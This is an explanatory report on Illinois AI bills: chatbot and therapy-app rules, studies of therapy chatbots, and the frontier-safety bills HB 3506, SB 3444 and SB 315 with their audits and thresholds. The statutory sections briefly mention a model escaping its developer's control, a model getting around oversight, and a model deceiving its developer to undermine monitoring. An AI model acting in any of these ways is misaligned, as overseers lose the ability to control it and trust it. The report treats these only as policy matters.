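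Technology companies fought SB 316 in the House. CCIA, a trade group for communications and technology firms, argued in its *Comments on Illinois SB 316* (2026) that the bill would cover workplace software and push companies to collect data on users' ages. The complaint about workplace software seems overstated, since the bill already exempts bots designed and marketed mainly for business use. The complaint about data collection has some force, because the bill would make operators responsible for what they could infer about a user's age, although it would not require them to collect new data. On May 27, NetChoice warned in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 316* (2026) of unlimited liability for AI behavior that no developer could foresee.

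SB 316 does not appear to have become law, though the House's final action on it is unclear. Two other Senate bills on AI companions also made little progress. Edly-Allen's *Companion AI Protection Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) went to a panel on AI and social media in February. SB 3384 went back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to FastDemocracy's *AI Companion Model Safety Act* (2026). In the House, Didech's HB 4705 also covered chatbots.

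Morgan does not seem to have been involved in SB 316. He is known to have co-sponsored two other bills in the package, SB 315 on the most powerful models and SB 318 on bots that buy up tickets.

### The dispute over the ban

A chatbot can help some people, at least under supervision. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College had built for the purpose. Of 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders, 106 got access to Therabot for four weeks and 104 went on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, scores on a 27-point scale fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points without it.

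The difference is substantial, but the waiting-list group received no treatment from the study, so the trial can't show that Therabot works as well as a therapist. Some of the improvement may also have come from participants expecting to get better. The researchers monitored the conversations and stepped in when a participant seemed at risk or the chatbot gave a bad answer. Heinz said that no generative AI system was ready to work in mental health entirely on its own.

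In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) sent AI models messages that suggested suicidal thoughts, delusions and other serious symptoms, and judged the replies against professional guidelines for therapists. The models replied inappropriately roughly a fifth of the time, while 16 human therapists replied appropriately 93 percent of the time. Commercial therapy chatbots did worse than the general models. When a user mentioned losing a job and then asked about tall bridges in New York, one therapy chatbot gave the height of the Brooklyn Bridge's towers.

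Those messages were short tests written by researchers, and the models are now several generations old. Current models may do much better, so the exact failure rates are a poor guide to the risk in late 2026. The study still supports one of the sponsors' points, that a product marketed for therapy was not necessarily safer than a general chatbot.

Moore and colleagues compared chatbots with therapists, which is the right test for someone who could see either. The Therabot trial is closer to the situation of someone who can't get a therapist, for whom the alternative is often no treatment. According to Dartmouth's announcement of the trial, the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. HB 1806 provides no money for more therapists and makes no exception for a chatbot that has succeeded in a trial. Offering Therabot to the public in Illinois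 as treatment would break the law, even if clinicians monitored it.

Ash's makers made a related complaint, telling their Illinois users that the law had banned apps like theirs while leaving riskier general chatbots available. This is probably the best argument against HB 1806, because the ban may not protect people who lose a therapy app if they turn to a general chatbot instead. No one seems to have measured what Ash's former users in Illinois did next.

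The law's supporters reply that bad care does not solve a shortage of care. At a 2024 hearing, a witness told House members that regulators should warn against treating AI as "a cheaper alternative to expert medical care", according to IDFPR. The Consumer Federation of America, which backed the law, pointed to chatbots that posed as licensed therapists, made up license numbers and falsely promised confidentiality. A narrower law like Tennessee's could address much of that deception without banning treatment by AI.

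The supporters also have an interest in the law. IDFPR's announcement listed protecting the jobs of behavioral health providers among its benefits, and the association that proposed the bill represents some of those providers. That is a reason to want better evidence than anecdotes, though it doesn't make their safety concerns wrong. Hillman responded to the charge of blocking innovation by saying that AI can support the mental health system but "doesn't belong in the therapist's chair".

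## Frontier safety: the failure of HB 3506 and the passage of SB 315

HB 3506 and SB 315 regulate the companies that train the most powerful AI models, regardless of how the models are later used. Both require developers to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes and to hire an outside firm each year to check that they followed it. The House did not vote on HB 3506 in 2025, but it passed SB 315 a year later by 110 to 0.

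### HB 3506 as filed

Didech filed HB 3506 in February 2025. The original text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025), would have applied to any developer that had trained a foundation model with computing power worth at least $100 million at cloud rental prices. A foundation model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a general-purpose model trained on broad data.

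These developers would have had to publish and follow a safety and security protocol, a detailed plan for managing "critical risks". The bill defined a critical risk as a foreseeable and non-trivial risk that a model would kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come about in one of four ways:

- someone creates and releases a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
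- a cyberattack
- the model does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, with little human involvement
- the model escapes the control of its developer or user

Each developer would have set its own limits on intolerable risk, but it would have had to justify them in public and explain what it would do if a model exceeded one.

HB 3506 would have required developers to publish a report on their risk assessments every 90 days. Each report would have described the dangerous capabilities of the developer's riskiest model, even if that model was unreleased, so outsiders would have learned about systems still used only internally. Developers would also have had to keep test records for five years, in enough detail for other experts to repeat the tests.

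A third-party auditor would have checked once a year whether the developer had followed its protocol, and flagged any part too vague to check. The developer would have published the audit within 90 days, leaving out trade secrets and information that could endanger public safety or national security. Employees would have been able to raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and the bill would have extended the state's whistleblower law to those who warned the attorney general.

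The attorney general could have sought up to $1 million for a violation, or a court order against a developer that posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. Courts deciding whether a developer had been careless would also have had to consider the quality of its protocol and how its precautions compared with those of its competitors. This would have made a company with unusually weak precautions easier to sue after a disaster, and might have cost developers more than the fines.

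### How Didech narrowed the bill, and why it stalled

Didech rewrote the bill twice in the spring of 2025. His first rewrite, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to House Bill 3506* (2025), covered only "large developers". These were companies that had trained at least one model costing $5 million in computing power and had spent at least $100 million in total on training models over the previous 12 months.

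The amended bill was narrower than the original in one respect, since it would eventually have stopped covering a company that had trained one $100 million model and then stopped. But it was broader in another, because it added up spending on several models. A company that trained four models for $30 million each in a year would have been covered by the amended bill but not the original.

The amendment raised the standard for a critical risk from "non-trivial" to "material" and removed escape from control as a separate kind of harm, although developers would still have had to test for it. It was tougher on retaliation, and an employee whom a company punished for giving a warning could have sued for back pay, other damages and a $10,000 penalty payable to the employee.

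The House cybersecurity committee adopted the amendment on March 20 and approved the bill 7 to 4. The Illinois Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, saying it was "inherently problematic" to comply with and would expose trade secrets. The objection about trade secrets seems overstated, because developers could have redacted them from everything they published. Still, a company and the attorney general could easily have disagreed about what counted as a trade secret.

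Didech offered further concessions on April 8 in Amendment 2, which would have required reports every 180 days instead of every 90. Developers would no longer have had to publish their audits, only to keep them for five years and show them to the attorney general on request. That would have met much of the Chamber's objection but kept the audits from the public.

The committee never voted on Amendment 2. Three days after Didech filed it, the bill missed its deadline and went back to the Rules Committee. FastDemocracy's *HB 3506* shows no progress since then, and SB 315 has removed most of the reason to revive it.

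### The competing bills of 2026

Didech tried again with HB 4705, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. It replaced the cost test with the 10^26-operation threshold that SB 315 later used, and lowered the harm threshold from 100 people to 50. It would also have required large chatbot providers to publish plans for protecting children.

Unlike HB 3506 and SB 315, HB 4705 would have prohibited large developers from using or deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk".

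One of the senators' own versions, *SB3312* (2026), had the same short title as the later SB 315 and would have required published safety frameworks and incident reports to the state's emergency management agency. It went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on May 22, the day after the Senate passed SB 315.

Sen. Bill Cunningham's SB 3444, by contrast, would have shielded a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). If a model had helped someone build a chemical weapon that killed 200 people, the victims' families could not have won damages from the developer by showing that it had been careless.

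Munis (2026) reported in April, in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, that OpenAI backed SB 3444. The company said the bill's approach would reduce serious risks while getting the technology to people and businesses. Its competitor Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported SB 3261, which shared much of its language with HB 4705.

Two law professors interviewed by Munis agreed with Anthropic about the shield. Anat Lior of Drexel University said the law usually holds companies responsible for highly dangerous activities whatever their state of mind, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness set "the bar very low". Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible". Weil was not a neutral observer, since he has worked with legislators elsewhere on bills to increase developers' liability. But the bill did offer developers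 a lot of protection in return for publishing two documents.

WIRED reported in *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill* that Chris Lehane, who leads OpenAI's policy work, later said the company's blanket support for SB 3444 had been an oversight and that it had never supported the liability shield. His account is hard to believe, since the shield was the bill's main provision. SB 3444 went back to the Assignments Committee on the same day as SB 3312.

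### How SB 315 passed

SB 315 began as a placeholder. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* (2025) made a technical change to the title of the Predatory Loan Prevention Act, repeating the word "the". Edly-Allen replaced that text, then revised the replacement through three more amendments. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on May 21, 2026, and the House passed it six days later.

HB 3506 had two sponsors, both Democrats. LegiScan lists 91 sponsors for SB 315, including the Democratic speaker of the House and the Republican leaders of both chambers. Cunningham, who had sponsored the liability shield, also became a sponsor.

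OpenAI endorsed SB 315, and Anthropic says it was the first AI company to do so. Laws in other states probably explain much of their support. California had enacted SB 53, its frontier AI law, in September 2025, and New York's governor had signed the RAISE Act that December. Schweikert, of Capitol News Illinois, reported that legislators modeled SB 315 on the two laws. Large developers were therefore going to have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents even without SB 315, whereas HB 3506 would have made Illinois the first state to require this.

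Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have created a de facto national standard, because developers will offer their models in all three states. The laws still differ in detail. California gives a developer 15 days to report most serious incidents, while New York and Illinois give it 72 hours. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, but New York and Illinois can seek $3 million for repeat violations.

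### What SB 315 requires

The enrolled *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* puts most of its duties on large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a frontier model and whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about new models and report incidents, but the act's fines of up to $3 million apply only to large developers.

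The table compares SB 315 with HB 3506 as the committee amended it.

| | HB 3506, as amended | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers that spent at least $100 million on computing power for models in 12 months, including one model costing at least $5 million | Developers of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in group revenue |
| Harm threshold | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident |
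| Risk reports | Public, every 90 days | Public, with each new or substantially modified frontier model; confidential summaries on internal use, normally every three months |
| Audit | Yearly; developer publishes a redacted report within 90 days | Yearly; developer publishes a summary and redacted report within 30 days |
| Incident reporting | No duty to report to the state; the protocol sets out the developer's own policy | To the state within 72 hours; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
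| Penalties | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |

SB 315 takes effect in stages. From January 1, 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, naming their main owners and people the state can contact. A company that operates a frontier model in Illinois without filing one risks a penalty of $1,000 a day. The agency therefore needs a form, a fee and a way to receive incident reports by January 1.

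The duties to report incidents, publish transparency reports and protect whistleblowers also start on that date. The frontier AI framework and audit requirements start on January 1, 2028. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after early October 2027 gets 90 days before its audit duty begins.

From 2027, a large developer must summarize the risk assessments it made under its framework, but Illinois doesn't require it to have a framework until 2028. This gap may not matter much in practice, because California's law already requires a framework.

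The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities and what it does about them. It must also cover the security of unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to copy it. It must address the risks from the company's internal use of its models, including that a model might get around human oversight. The act lets the developer set the limits. It doesn't forbid the release of a dangerous model or give the attorney general the power, proposed in HB 3506, to ask a court to stop one.

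SB 315 requires a developer to report the theft of a frontier model's weights only if someone dies or is injured as a result. HB 4705 would have counted any theft of the weights as a reportable incident. Under SB 315, the state's emergency agency might not learn of a theft until the thief has used the model to hurt someone.

A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to undermine its monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This applies even if no one was hurt. The public can't obtain individual incident reports, but the agency must publish combined, anonymous information about them in a yearly report to legislators, starting by January 1, 2029.

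Only the attorney general can sue for the larger fines. The act gives victims no new right to sue, but it also doesn't limit their existing rights, so developers did not get the protection that SB 3444 offered. A $1 million fine would be 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. It would matter little to the biggest developers, although a public finding that they had broken a safety law might hurt them more.

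### Counting computing power

SB 315 counts the operations in a model's original training run together with those in any later fine-tuning or other major changes by the developer. Suppose a company uses 8×10^25 operations to train a model and another 3×10^25 to fine-tune it. The total is 1.1×10^26, so the model is a frontier model, although neither stage would have passed the threshold alone.

The threshold is based on computing power rather than danger. A highly capable model built with 9×10^25 operations in total, including fine-tuning, would not count as a frontier model in Illinois. Its developer could release it without publishing a transparency report under the act and would not have to report incidents involving it.

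The same developer could still fall under the law because of another model, since training just one model with more than 10^26 operations makes a company a frontier developer. If its group also passed the revenue threshold, it would need a framework and a yearly audit. The framework would have to cover only its models above 10^26 operations, though it could include the others voluntarily.

HB 3506's cost test would have set a different threshold from SB 315's. If a rented chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $139 million. A model trained with 6×10^25 operations costs about $83 million, so a company that trained two of them in a year would have spent about $167 million. HB 3506 as amended would have covered that company, but SB 315 would not.

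A cost test becomes looser as computing power gets cheaper. If the price fell by half, $100 million would buy twice as many operations, and a developer could train a much stronger model before the law applied. A test based on a fixed number of operations avoids that problem, but neither test works well when developers learn to build better models with the same computing power.

HB 4705 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a frontier model by rule. Under SB 315, the emergency management agency can only recommend changes in its yearly report, and legislators would have to pass another bill to make them. Since the first report isn't due until January 2029, the definition could be badly out of date before anyone changes it.

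### The dispute over audits

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York legislators had passed a similar requirement, but that it was removed from the RAISE Act during months of negotiations in which the industry had heavy influence.

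The trade groups NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress opposed SB 315, arguing that the audit requirement was premature because there were no certified AI safety auditors and no settled methods or standards for them to use. The NYU center calls this argument weak. It is at least weaker than it would have been against HB 3506, because SB 315 gives auditors almost eighteen months from its signing to prepare. But the act requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which barely exist in AI safety, so the first audits could vary a lot in quality.

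More seriously, a compliance audit does not show that a model is safe. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model could help someone build biological weapons. The auditor can confirm that the company ran the test and followed its rules for responding to the result, but does not have to decide whether the test would catch a dangerous model.

A company with a vague framework might pass an audit more easily than one that makes demanding promises. HB 3506 would have required auditors to point out where a protocol was too unclear to check. SB 315 dropped that requirement, though it does require a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls. Outsiders can also read the published frameworks and criticize weak ones.

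The developer chooses and pays its auditor, as companies do for financial audits. The act prohibits either from having a financial interest in the other and bars fees that depend on the audit's result, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

The auditor can see the developer's unredacted safety documents, but the developer may insist that the documents stay on its premises and may restrict note-taking. State officials are entitled only to a redacted copy of the audit report. HB 3506 would have let the attorney general read the full report on request, even with the concessions that Didech offered in April 2025.
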